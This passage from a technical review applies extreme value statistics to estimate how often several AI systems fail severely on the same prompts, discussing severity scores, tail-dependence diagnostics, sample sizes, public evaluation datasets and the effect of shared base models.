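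Grading can hide joint failures as well as create them. Kim and colleagues tested language models as judges of other models' answers, without a reliable answer key. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is grading marks the wrong answer as correct. As a result, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same developer. If a judge shared a mistake with the whole pool, the joint failure would not appear in the data.

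### Evidence about the tail

The pairwise studies support a positive relationship between language models' errors in the bulk of the data, but its strength is uncertain. The 60% agreement rate on Helm, the forecasting correlation of 0.77 and the tetrachoric correlation of 0.78 on MATH-500 measure different things, and each may be too high for a different reason. None of the three is a suitable input for a tail graph.

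The evidence about whole pools of models comes from how often every model fails together, which is close to zero in Chen's corrected data and at most 3.5% on the medical questions. These figures only separate pass from fail, so they don't show whether models that fail together also tend to have their most severe failures together.

The forecasts and résumé ratings could provide severity scores, for example from the size of each error, but the samples are small. A threshold at the 95% quantile would leave about 28 exceedances per model for the forecasts and 22 for the résumés with human ratings. An entry of Γ estimated from one conditioning system would then have a standard error, by the approximation given earlier, of 27% of its value for the forecasts and 30% for the résumés. The forecasting study also has only three models, so its tail graph could have at most three edges.

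As of December 2026, no published study appears to have estimated χ or Γ for the failures of AI systems, or fitted any extremal graph to them. It is therefore unknown whether their severe failures are asymptotically dependent, as a Hüsler-Reiss model requires.

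## What kind of failure score has a tail that can be modelled?

To estimate Γ, we compare how extreme two systems' answers are on the same prompt. This requires a severity score that still distinguishes bad answers from worse ones among each system's worst few per cent.

### Why pass/fail marks are not enough

Suppose systems A, B and C all fail the same four prompts out of 1,000, where a score of 50 or more counts as a failure. The table shows invented scores for those four prompts.

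| Prompt | Mark for all three | Score for A | Score for B | Score for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fail | 97 | 95 | 52 |
| 2 | fail | 84 | 86 | 61 |
| 3 | fail | 66 | 70 | 79 |
| 4 | fail | 53 | 55 | 98 |

The marks are identical for every pair of systems, but the scores differ. If we raise the threshold from 50 to 80, A and B still fail together on two prompts, but A and C no longer fail together on any. With k = 4, Γ̂ is 0 for A and B, because their ranks match exactly, and 1.04 for A and C.

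With marks alone, the four failures tie for worst and there is no higher threshold to try, so the estimate depends on how the software handles ties. If it gives tied prompts their average rank, Γ̂ is 0 for all three pairs. If it puts them in random order, Γ̂ approaches 2 as the number of shared failures grows, because each system's log rank has a variance of about 1. A Γ of 2 means a χ of 0.48, even though the systems fail on exactly the same prompts.

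Average ranks also make the estimate depend on how often the systems fail. For two systems that share 62% of their failures, with k set to the number of failures, Γ̂ in a large set of prompts is about 1.4 if each system fails 10% of them and about 5.0 if each fails 1%. This calculation uses only the failure rates and the overlap, so the resulting graph would contain no information beyond the pairwise joint failure rates.

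An analyst might try to turn marks into continuous scores with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. In their model, the probability that system m passes prompt j is

1 / (1 + exp{−a_j(θ_m − b_j)}),

where θ_m is the system's ability, b_j is the prompt's difficulty and a_j sets how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. The fitted probabilities are continuous, but the formula largely fixes how they depend on one another. If every a_j is the same, all systems rank the prompts in the same order, and Γ̂ is zero for every pair whatever the data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues rejected that version on all eight benchmarks. Letting a_j vary still leaves one ability per system, so a weakness that only two systems share would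 hardly show.

### The probability of a bad answer

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can get a harmless answer on one attempt and a harmful one on the next. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a prompt's elicitation probability as the chance that an answer to it shows a specified bad behaviour. Two prompts that both get a harmless answer when tried once may have elicitation probabilities of one in a hundred and one in a billion, so this score is useful even when an evaluation contains no failures.

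Jones and colleagues used it to forecast the worst prompts in a large deployment from a small evaluation. They convert each probability p to ψ = −log(−log p), take the ten highest values and fit a straight line,

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b,

where S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ. The slope a is negative. Extending the line gives the score that one prompt in n should exceed, −(log n + b)/a. Extreme value theory predicts such a line for a broad class of distributions.

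Each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in an evaluation of 1,000 prompts, one prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. Between these two levels, −log₁₀ p shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase in n, one prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of at least 0.2%, one in 100,000 at least 1.7%, and one in a million at least 6.5%.

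The main tests used requests for dangerous information, with evaluations of 100 to 1,000 prompts and simulated deployments of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. Its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a normal distribution fitted to all the ψ scores. Using only the highest scores also avoided many dangerous underestimates. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal distribution.

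These tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same computer-generated sets. The method did worse on real prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied it to user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven language models they tested. They attribute such errors partly to curvature in the tail and partly to rare kinds of prompt that appear in deployment but not in the evaluation. More flexible curves can help with curvature, but no forecasting method can predict scores on a kind of prompt missing from the evaluation if common prompts carry little information about it.

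A tail graph does not need the straight line. It uses ranks, so p, log p and ψ all give the same Γ̂. But it has the same problem with rare kinds, because two systems may fail together on a kind of prompt that is missing from the table.

### Measuring small probabilities

The version of the score that takes the least compute is the probability that a system assigns to one fixed harmful text, which requires a single pass through the model. It works less well for comparing systems, because two systems may be equally likely to give harmful advice but word it differently, and their scores would then differ only because of the wording. The evaluator also needs access to the systems' word probabilities.

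The alternative is to sample many answers and have a judge, usually another model, mark each one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) did this for five models on the same 313 harmful queries. The table gives the share of queries that produced at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One answer per query | 10,000 answers per query |
|---|---|---|
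| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Angell and colleagues sampled from an altered version of each model that gives harmful answers more often, then reweighted the results to reflect the original model. With 10 to 20 times fewer answers, this method matched the estimates from plain sampling, but it requires access to the model's weights.

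They also found that harmless-looking rewordings can shift the probability by several orders of magnitude. For one query, the worst of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's probability from about one in a million to 0.19. Each row in the table therefore describes only one wording of a request.

They used these rewordings to test whether the distribution of scores in one set of queries predicts the worst score in another. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. The predictions were accurate. However, the 7,725 rewordings came from only 309 queries, and a random split put versions of the same queries in both sets, so the test gives little evidence about new kinds of request.

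### Running the same prompts on several systems

Jones et al. and Angell et al. both model one system at a time. Suppose their methods show that for each of two systems, one prompt in 100,000 has an elicitation probability above 0.5. In a deployment of 10 million prompts, each system then has about 100 such prompts. If χ is 0.62 and the limit is already a good approximation, the two systems share about 62 of them. If the systems' scores are independent, the chance that they share any is about one in 1,000. The single-system forecasts are the same either way, so only scores for both systems on the same prompts can distinguish the two cases.

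For a given prompt, the systems sample their answers separately, so the chance that both answer badly is the product of their elicitation probabilities. The tail therefore matters more for joint failures than for single ones, because joint failures come mostly from prompts on which both probabilities are high. If two systems each have a probability of 0.0001 on each of 10,000 prompts, we expect one failure from each system but only 0.0001 joint failures.

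Angell and colleagues' table of 313 queries by five models has the right form but is small. A threshold at the 95% quantile leaves 16 exceedances per model. By the earlier approximation, an estimate of Γ from one conditioning model would then have a standard error of 35% of its value.

The table also has ties at its lower end, which matter because the empirical variogram uses each system's rank on the other systems' worst prompts. On 82% of the queries, Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer in 10,000 attempts. Reweighted sampling can separate some of these queries, and on one of them it estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 × 10⁻¹². But Angell and colleagues could check their estimates only against 10,000 plain samples, which provide almost no information about probabilities that small. The censored likelihood that Engelke and Hitz used is safer here than the empirical variogram.

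### Grades from judges

An elicitation probability measures how often a specified failure happens, not how bad it is. Human or model judges can grade the severity of an answer, but usually on a coarse scale. The judge that Angell and colleagues used for harmful answers has five grades: 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. If 3% of a system's answers get the worst grade, they all tie, so we cannot study anything rarer than the worst 3%.

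A finer scale can still leave many answers with the same grade. For flattery and invented facts, Angell and colleagues had a model grade answers from 0 to 100. With 10,000 prompts, a system's worst 5% are 500 answers. If their grades are all whole numbers from 90 to 100, there are only 11 possible values, or about 45 answers per value. A maximum grade is a problem only if many answers receive it.

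Averaging the grades of several answers breaks many ties. With five possible grades, the average over ten answers can take 41 values. But averaging scores a prompt with ten mildly bad answers (0.25) as worse than one with a single catastrophic answer and nine harmless ones (0.1), and an evaluator who cares most about catastrophes would want the opposite order. Adding random noise to break ties is worse, because it raises Γ̂ even for systems that fail in exactly the same way.

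A grade should also cover only one kind of failure. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that, across 134 models, those that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a test of answering harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. If a single severity score mixed harmful answers with needless refusals, a permissive system's worst scores could come from harmful answers and a strict system's from needless refusals.

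### Measured losses

The score with the clearest meaning is a measured loss, such as money lost, time wasted or the size of a numerical error. Losses rarely tie, and a given loss means the same thing for every system.

Real incidents rarely provide the necessary table of scores for several systems on the same inputs. An incident report typically describes what one system did and the harm that followed, but not what other systems would have done with the same input. An evaluator would have to replay the input on each of them and estimate the harm their answers would cause. People also mostly report incidents bad enough to notice, so the moderate scores needed for ranking are missing.

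Simulated tasks avoid these problems, but there are usually few of them. AIMS's *Measurement Data Bank*, a catalogue of evaluation data run by a Stanford University lab, includes two simulations in which AI agents run a business. One covers 18 systems and three tasks, and the other covers seven systems and one task. Neither has enough rows to estimate a tail.

### Bad for that system, or bad in itself?

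Ranking makes the worst 5% of every system's answers extreme by definition. Suppose system A fails 10% of 10,000 prompts and system B fails 0.1%. With a threshold at the 95% quantile, each has 500 exceedances. All of A's are failures, but only 10 of B's are. The other 490 are acceptable answers that are slightly worse than B's usual ones, and the estimated Γ would mostly reflect where those occur.

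This can realistically happen in safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) reports substantial ceiling effects in them, meaning that many systems score close to the maximum. When Angell and colleagues took one answer per query, Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to only one of 313 queries, so at most one of its 16 worst answers could be a failure.

Relative extremes can still be useful if near misses have the same causes as real failures. Forecasting failures from an evaluation that had none requires the same assumption. An evaluator can partly check this assumption by reading each system's worst answers, and should report how many of the exceedances are actual failures.

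A stricter remedy is an absolute floor, under which a prompt counts as extreme for a system only if its score passes a fixed severity. This leaves fewer exceedances to estimate from. If we keep k equal for all systems, the safest one determines it. With system B in the pool, k is 10, and the standard error of an estimate from one conditioning system is about 45% of its value. We would need 88,000 prompts to get 88 exceedances per system, the number the flight-delay study had per airport. Dropping B would solve the problem, but B is the system a buyer would most like to know about. Harder prompts would produce more failures, but the graph would then describe those prompts and not ordinary use.

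Another remedy keeps the ranks for estimating Γ and models each system's severity separately. For scores above a high threshold u, Engelke and colleagues give the standard approximation in their review,

P(S > s | S > u) ≈ [1 + γ(s − u)/σ]^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale and γ sets how heavy the tail is. The fitted curve shows how rare a given severity is for each system, and the Hüsler-Reiss model then gives the chance that several systems reach it together.

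Suppose a certain severity is a one-in-100 event for A and a one-in-10,000 event for B, and their Γ is 4. Their χ is only 0.32. But the probability that both reach that severity on the same prompt is

1/100 + 1/10,000 − V(100, 10,000) ≈ 0.000095.

So A fails this badly on 95% of the prompts where B does, while B fails this badly on only about 1% of the prompts where A does. B is therefore a good backup for A, but not vice versa. Neither χ nor the tail graph shows this difference.

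This approach adds two parameters per system and needs a severity scale on which 90 means the same for every system. It also relies on extrapolating each system's tail, which can fail in the ways Schwarzer and Niekum describe. The formula is for continuous scores, so it suits measured losses better than a judge's five grades.

### Which data are public?

Several groups have published large tables of results for many systems on the same prompts, but most contain only right-or-wrong marks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues marked one answer per prompt, generated with no randomness, so their marks cannot be used to estimate elicitation probabilities. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) tested 65 models on the same 109,564 questions, but they also recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong.

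Stanford's AIMS catalogue lists 270 benchmarks and 92.1 million responses. Its *Fantastic Bugs* entry contains marks from Truong and colleagues' search for faulty questions. Its *Do-Not-Answer* entry records a type of action, such as a refusal, alongside each mark for harm. Its *AIR-Bench 2024* entry covers risks named in government regulations and company policies and includes the judges' intermediate grades. The table compares these with other relevant entries, using the catalogue's prompt counts, which sometimes include several versions of a question.

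| Data | Systems | Prompts | What each cell contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca Rivera and colleagues | 192 | 5,255 | Mark |
| Krumdick and colleagues | 65 | 109,564 | Mark |
| Fantastic Bugs | 180 | 21,905 | Mark |
| Do-Not-Answer | 6 | 938 | Mark and one of six action classes |
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 66 | 7,723 | Grade from 0 to 1 |
| HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests | 81 | 403 | Grade from 0 to 1 |
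| Large Language Monkeys, repeated attempts at problems | 13 | 525 | Mark for each attempt |
| FGBench, questions about molecules | 8 | 7,146 | Mark or squared error |
| LLM-Uncertainty-Bench, multiple-choice questions | 25 | 149,793 | Score for each of six options |

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduced OpenEval, another large collection, with more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models. Each response has one or more scores, depending on the benchmark. Each benchmark covers between 11 and 252 models, so an analyst would have to find one with both fine-grained scores and enough models.

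Among harm benchmarks, AIR-Bench 2024 has the most suitable size. A 95% threshold would leave about 386 exceedances per system if there were no ties. But the grades are coarse, and AIMS marks the benchmark as saturated, so many of the safer systems' exceedances may not be failures.

LLM-Uncertainty-Bench looks better for a first trial of the method. The analyst can convert its option scores to probabilities and use −log of the probability given to the correct option as a continuous severity score, which is highest when a model is confidently wrong. This score measures misplaced confidence on exam-style questions rather than harm, and the analyst would first have to check the answer keys for the questions with the highest severity scores.

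## How can one tell whether failures are dependent in the tail, and how many prompts does that take?

An evaluator with a good table of severity scores should check for tail dependence before fitting a graph, because a Hüsler-Reiss fit gives every pair a positive χ even when the true value is zero.

### Two pairs that look alike at the 95% threshold

Two pairs from earlier sections show how hard it can be to tell whether failures are dependent in the tail. The normal pair with correlation 0.8 has a χ of zero. The shared-difficulty pair, whose scores combine a common exponential difficulty with separate normal luck, has a χ of 0.48. The table gives the number of system A's exceedances that system B should share over 10,000 prompts.

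| Threshold | Exceedances per system | Shared, normal pair | Shared, shared-difficulty pair | Standard error of each count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 248 | 240 | 11 |
| 99% | 100 | 38 | 48 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 10 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.5 |

At the 95% threshold, the two counts differ by less than one standard error. A Hüsler-Reiss model matched to the normal pair at this threshold has a Γ of about 1.9. It predicts that the systems share half of their exceedances at every higher threshold too, but the normal pair's true share at 99.9% is 26%.

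*Exceedance-based nonlinear regression of tail dependence* (Mhalla, Opitz and Chavez-Demoulin, 2018) derives an approximate formula for this error at any correlation and threshold. The error shrinks to zero as the threshold rises, but very slowly when the correlation is high. Two jointly normal variables with a correlation of 0.95 share 74% of their exceedances at the 95% threshold, 67% at 99% and still 59% at 99.9%.

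### Plotting χ against the threshold

The simplest diagnostic is a plot of χ(u), the chance that B's rank exceeds u when A's does, with confidence intervals, for thresholds u from about 0.90 to 0.995. If the curve levels off well above zero, a Hüsler-Reiss model is a reasonable basis for extrapolation. If it keeps falling, the evaluator can still report χ(u) at the thresholds that the data cover, but should not assume that χ stays constant beyond them.

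The curve is least certain at the high thresholds, where the two kinds of dependence differ most. Suppose we test whether the normal pair's share at the 99% threshold is below the shared-difficulty pair's 48%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, we need about 180 exceedances per system, or 18,000 prompts. At the 99.9% threshold the gap is twice as wide, but each exceedance takes ten times as many prompts, so the test would need more prompts overall.

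A falling curve doesn't prove that χ is zero. For example, a pair with a Student t copula is asymptotically dependent, but its curve can fall a long way before it levels off.

A stable result over a narrow range of thresholds also doesn't prove that χ is positive. Hentschel and colleagues clustered US airports by χ(0.95) and found that the clusters hardly changed for thresholds from 80% to 95%. This supports the grouping, but the normal pair's curve also falls only gradually over that range.

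A graph that stays stable as the threshold rises is even weaker evidence. In *Extremal Graphical Modeling with Latent Variables via Convex Optimization*, Engelke and Taeb (2024) fitted graphs to delays at 29 airports with thresholds of 85%, 90% and 95%, and only a few edges changed. Jointly normal scores would pass this check too. As the threshold rises, all the entries of their empirical variogram grow by roughly the same factor, and multiplying Γ by a constant doesn't move the zeros of Θ. An evaluator should therefore check whether the values of Γ̂ level off, as well as whether the edges stay the same.

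### The Ledford-Tawn coefficient

Ledford and Tawn (1996), in *Statistics for near independence in multivariate extreme values*, introduced a coefficient, η, that measures how quickly joint extremes become rarer. They assumed that

P(both ranks > u) = L(1 − u) × (1 − u)^(1/η),

where η lies between 0 and 1, and L is a slowly varying function, meaning that it changes more slowly than any power of 1 − u. Dividing by 1 − u gives χ(u), which therefore behaves like (1 − u)^(1/η − 1) apart from the slowly varying factor.

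If η equals 1 and L does not fall to zero, the pair is asymptotically dependent and χ is the limit of L. If η is below 1, χ is zero. An η between 0.5 and 1 means that joint extremes are more common than under independence, but the association fades further into the tail. Independent systems have an η of 0.5, and a lower η means that joint extremes are rarer than under independence.

For a normal pair with correlation ρ, η is (1 + ρ)/2, so it is 0.9 when ρ is 0.8. Each time we raise the threshold until each variable exceeds it a tenth as often, joint exceedances become about 10^(1/η) times rarer. This factor is 10 when η is 1, about 13 when η is 0.9 and 100 when η is 0.5.

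To estimate η, we convert each system's ranks to the log Pareto scale and take the smaller of the two values for each prompt. This minimum is high only when both systems do badly. Its excess over a high threshold is approximately exponential with mean η, so we estimate η by the average excess. If both systems exceed the threshold on m prompts, the standard error is about η/√m.

For the normal pair with correlation 0.8, the average excess over the 95% threshold is 0.86, below the limit of 0.9 because L is falling too. With 10,000 prompts and about 248 joint exceedances, a typical 95% confidence interval would run from 0.75 to 0.96. Around 14,000 prompts would give an 80% chance of rejecting η = 1. With a correlation of 0.95, the average excess is 0.94, and an 80% chance of rejection takes about 60,000 prompts.

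This makes η a better basis than the plot for deciding whether to use a Hüsler-Reiss model. If the interval for η lies clearly below 1, the pair does not belong in the model. An interval that includes 1 is much less informative, because it could mean tail dependence or too few prompts. The evaluator could then fit the model to describe the observed range, and also calculate the joint failure rate at more extreme thresholds using the lowest η in the interval. If the two estimates lead to different decisions, the evaluator needs more prompts.

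The evaluator must also check every pair, since one asymptotically independent pair puts the whole pool outside the Hüsler-Reiss family. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and 67 systems form 2,211. Even if all 45 pairs were asymptotically dependent, separate tests at the 5% level would wrongly reject dependence for about two of them on average, so the evaluator has to correct for multiple testing.

### Resampling the prompts

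The standard errors above treat prompts as independent and don't account for the thresholds coming from the same data. Resampling can account for both. We draw prompts at random with replacement until we have as many as in the original table, recalculate the thresholds, χ(u) and η, and repeat perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. Each draw must take a prompt's scores for all the systems together, because drawing them separately would destroy the dependence.

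Resampling must also keep related prompts together. In *Sandwich-adjusted Bayesian copula inference and model checks for joint laboratory extremes*, Aich, Murshed and colleagues (2026) resampled patients instead of emergency department visits because some patients had visited more than once. If a table contains 7,725 rewordings of 309 queries, as in the test by Angell and colleagues, an evaluator should resample the 309 queries.

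Aich and colleagues studied two blood measurements in 107,387 patients. Both measurements exceeded their 95th percentiles 1.63 times as often as they would have under independence (95% interval 1.49 to 1.77). They then fitted eight copula families and compared the joint rate each predicted with the observed rate. The Student t copula scored best on a criterion that measures fit to all the data, but it overestimated the joint rate at the 95th percentiles by 33%, while the family that scored worst overestimated it by only 4%.

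An evaluator can check a Hüsler-Reiss fit in the same way, by comparing the χ it gives for each pair with the observed χ(u) at several thresholds and resampling to estimate the uncertainty in the difference. This comparison is needed even if the fit has a good likelihood score, but it is unreliable in small samples. In simulations by Aich and colleagues with 512 rounded and clustered observations and no dependence, the check wrongly indicated a discrepancy at the 95th percentile in up to 23% of cases. Only about one joint exceedance is expected in a sample of that size.

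Resampling also breaks down when the systems share no exceedances, because most of the resampled tables will have none either and the interval will be far too narrow. An exact binomial interval is safer for such small counts.

### What ten exceedances can show

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 prompts and uses a 99% threshold, so that each system exceeds its threshold on 10 of them. If system B is also extreme on 4 of system A's 10, the estimate of χ(0.99) is 40%, but the exact 95% interval runs from 12% to 74%. If the true value were 12%, 4 or more shared exceedances would occur only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 74%, 4 or fewer would be equally rare.

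For a Hüsler-Reiss pair, that interval corresponds to a Γ from 0.45 to 9.6. It also includes the values for the normal pair and the shared-difficulty pair. The four shared prompts are strong evidence of some dependence, since independent systems would share 0.1 prompts on average, and four or more only about twice in a million evaluations. But they don't show whether the dependence would persist at a higher threshold.

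If 10,000 prompts give 100 exceedances, 40 of them shared, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%. If 100,000 prompts give 1,000 exceedances, 400 of them shared, it runs from 37% to 43%. *Weak Signals and Heavy Tails* (Clémençon and Sabourin, 2026) notes that the error bounds for learning from extremes typically shrink like 1/√k, where k is the number of exceedances, so halving the error takes four times as many exceedances.

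### Models that allow asymptotic independence

If the diagnostics point to a χ of zero, the evaluator needs a model in which dependence can fade as the threshold rises. Janet Heffernan and Jonathan Tawn proposed the best-known one in 2004. It describes the other systems' scores on the prompts where one chosen system is extreme. On the log Pareto scale, if A's value x is high, B's value is

αx + x^β Z,

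where Z is a random variable independent of x. The data determine α, β and the distribution of Z.

The Hüsler-Reiss model is the special case with α = 1, β = 0 and a normal Z, where B's log value is A's plus a normally distributed difference. For a normal pair with correlation ρ, the limiting values are α = ρ² and β = 1/2, so as A's failures become more extreme, B's typically become less extreme relative to A's. With a correlation of 0.8, when A has a one-in-1,000 failure, B's median result is a one-in-149 failure. When A has a one-in-a-million failure, B's median is only one in 14,000.

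But this flexible method requires several separate models, which can contradict one another, as *Modelling non-stationary extremal dependence through a geometric approach* (Murphy-Barltrop, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025) points out. Ten AI systems would require ten models, one for each system taken as the extreme one. The model for system A's failures might give a different joint failure rate for A and B than the model for system B's failures.

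A simpler option is to reverse the ranks of a max-stable distribution, so that its lower tail describes the worst answers. A reversed Hüsler-Reiss distribution has η = 1/V(1, 1), which is 0.72 when Γ is 1. Mhalla and colleagues use such reversed distributions, called inverted max-stable models, for asymptotically independent data. They concluded that extreme nitrogen dioxide levels at different French monitoring stations were asymptotically independent.

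Other models cover both asymptotic dependence and asymptotic independence, so the analyst doesn't have to choose between them in advance. In *Self-thresholding angular-radial models of extremal dependence*, Leonelli and Gamerman (2026) estimate the threshold together with the rest of the model and calculate a probability for each kind. For fine particles and ozone in Beijing, they put the probability of asymptotic independence at 0.96, but both pollutants still exceeded their 90% quantiles on about two and a half days per warm season. In their simulations, the method was slow to separate asymptotic dependence from strong asymptotic independence, as their theory predicts.

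Graphical models for asymptotically independent data are much less developed, and a 2024 review by Engelke and colleagues called them "still fairly unexplored". *Conditional Extremes with Graphical Models* (2024) combines Heffernan and Tawn's approach with graphs, so it is the most natural alternative for a pool of systems whose χ may be zero.

Even when every pair has a χ of zero, a third system may offer little protection once two have failed. *Asymptotic independence in higher dimensions and its implications on risk management* (2024) shows that this can happen with jointly normal variables. Suppose A and B have a correlation of 0.6 with each other and 0.85 with C. If A and B both score t standard deviations above average, C's expected score is 1.06t. As the threshold rises, it becomes very rare for A and B to both fail severely, but when they do, C almost always does too.

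### How many prompts a graph needs

The number of prompts needed for a graph depends on the number of systems, the threshold and the estimation method. At the 95% threshold, the 330 mathematics problems in Chen's study would leave about 16 exceedances for each of the 67 models. By the approximation used earlier, a Γ estimate from one conditioning system needs 200 exceedances per system to have a standard error of 10%, which takes 4,000 prompts at that threshold.

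Engelke and Taeb's latent-variable estimator, which allows for unobserved common causes, has the most demanding theoretical requirement. They prove that it recovers the correct graph with high probability if k is at least of order p² log p, where p is the number of observed systems, and other conditions hold. The table shows the k this would require if the unknown multiplying constant were 1.

| Systems | p² log p | Prompts at a 95% threshold | Prompts if k = n^0.65 |
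|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 4,600 | 4,300 |
| 20 | 1,200 | 24,000 | 54,000 |
| 67 | 19,000 | 380,000 | 3.8 million |

The last column follows the rule from Engelke and Taeb's simulations. In theory, k has to grow more slowly than the number of prompts n, so that the threshold becomes more extreme as the data increase. With a fixed 95% threshold, extra prompts reduce the noise but not the error from using answers that aren't extreme enough.

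These figures indicate scale and are not requirements. The true constant depends on features of the unknown model, such as the strength of its weakest edge and how many edges each system has. Engelke and Taeb suspect, but have not proved, that k of order p would be enough. In their analysis of 29 airports, they used 360 exceedances per airport, although p² log p is about 2,800.

EGlearn, which does not model unobserved causes, needs k to be large only compared with log p, because the random error in its estimate of Γ is of order √(log p / k). Going from 10 to 67 systems multiplies log p by 1.8, but it multiplies p² log p by 82. This rate also leaves out constants that depend on the true graph. The flight-delay study learned useful graphs of 29 airports with k = 88, which corresponds to about 1,760 prompts at a 95% threshold.

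Among the public datasets described earlier, AIR-Bench 2024 has 66 systems and would leave at most a few hundred exceedances for each, compared with a p² log p of about 18,000. A few hundred exceedances might be enough for EGlearn if the grades were finer. LLM-Uncertainty-Bench has 25 systems and would leave about 7,500 exceedances, well above its p² log p of 2,000, although repeated versions of the same question would reduce the independent information.

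For a small pool, checking the model's main assumption may therefore take more data than estimating the graph. Estimating the graph for ten systems takes 4,600 prompts, but distinguishing a normal pair with correlation 0.8 from an asymptotically dependent pair takes about 14,000. An evaluator with 5,000 prompts could get a plausible graph but not be able to tell whether its positive χ values reflect asymptotic dependence.

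### Testing more of the dangerous prompts

An evaluator can get more exceedances from the same number of prompts by including more of the kinds that cause severe failures. Suppose 2% of the prompts in ordinary use are risky, such as those about medical emergencies. Among 10,000 prompts drawn from ordinary use, A has 100 answers in its worst 1%, 80 to risky prompts and 20 to others. If the evaluator instead draws 5,000 risky prompts and 5,000 others, about 2,000 of the risky prompts and 10 of the others will produce answers that bad.

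The 2,010 exceedances no longer represent ordinary use, so each prompt needs a weight equal to its kind's share of ordinary use divided by that kind's share of the sample. The weight is 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 for a risky prompt and 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 for any other. The evaluator has to apply the weights throughout, including in the ranks, the thresholds, χ(u) and the variances that make up Γ̂.

Uneven weights reduce the benefit. A common measure of the equivalent number of equally weighted observations is

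(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights),

which is about 240 here. That is still more than twice the 100 exceedances from the ordinary sample, but far below 2,010. Each of the 10 ordinary prompts counts as much as 49 risky ones, so a single faulty question among them could noticeably change the result. Drawing fewer risky prompts and more ordinary ones would make the weights less uneven.

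Weighting works only if the evaluator knows how common each kind of prompt is in ordinary use and has included every kind that matters. It cannot correct for prompts chosen because a particular system had failed on them, unless the chance of selecting each prompt is known. The guarantees for EGlearn and the latent-variable estimator also assume independent, equally weighted prompts from a single distribution, so they do not cover a reweighted sample.

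If the evaluator cares only about risky prompts, analysing those alone without weights is simpler. The thresholds then refer to each system's worst answers to risky prompts, and χ and the graph may differ from those for ordinary use.

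## What do shared training data and other common causes do to the graph?

Edges in a tail graph can come from causes that aren't in the table, as in the earlier example of shared difficulty. Researchers have measured how some common causes, including shared training data and prompt difficulty, affect AI systems, but so far only in the bulk of the data.

### Shared data and shared base models

Developers usually build a language model by pretraining a base model on a very large collection of text, then post-training it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Two systems can share pretraining data, a base model, or post-training data.

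Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, separated the first two. They took 75 small base models (one billion parameters), from three separate pretraining runs on each of 25 data collections. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. They sent every model 3,212 disguised harmful requests, sampled 20 answers to each, and recorded how often the model failed to refuse. The table gives the average correlation between two models' failure rates across prompts, corrected for sampling noise.

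| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The base model | 0.984 |
| The pretraining data, but not the run | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Sharing a base model raised the correlation by 0.17, while sharing only the data raised it by 0.03. The training data collections differ in source, filtering and deduplication, so some probably overlap, and the 0.03 may understate the effect of data. The remaining 0.779 comes from what all 150 models have in common, including architecture, safety training and prompts.

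Even an exact repeat of a pretraining run behaved almost like a separate run. Chang and colleagues pretrained one base model twice more with the same data, data order and starting weights. Small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations still made the runs diverge, and the correlation between models built on different repeats was only about 0.84.

The differences were similar on prompts where a model nearly always failed. When one model failed on a prompt at least 90% of the time, a second model did too in 75% of cases if they shared a base model, 61% if they shared only the data, and 59% if they shared neither. These figures resemble χ, but such prompts were not rare, because the automatic judge put the average failure rate at 53%. Each failure rate is also based on only 20 answers and can take just 21 values, so many of each model's worst prompts probably tie.

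There is less evidence about the other links between systems. Spiro suggests that similar training on human feedback may help explain why three companies' models make correlated forecasting errors, but there are other possible explanations. Chang and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with different safety data, and sharing a base model made about the same difference as before. Measuring the effect of shared safety data would require comparing models trained on one set with models trained on the other.

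Distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's outputs, could pass on failures even if the two models share no weights. Researchers could test this by training copies of one base model on the outputs of different teacher models and checking whether each copy fails on the same prompts as its own teacher.

### Model families at equal accuracy

Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer agree more often on wrong answers, but such models may also be similar in accuracy and size. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) examined 15 models from five families, ranging from 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. To get each model's classification of true and false claims, they used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations.

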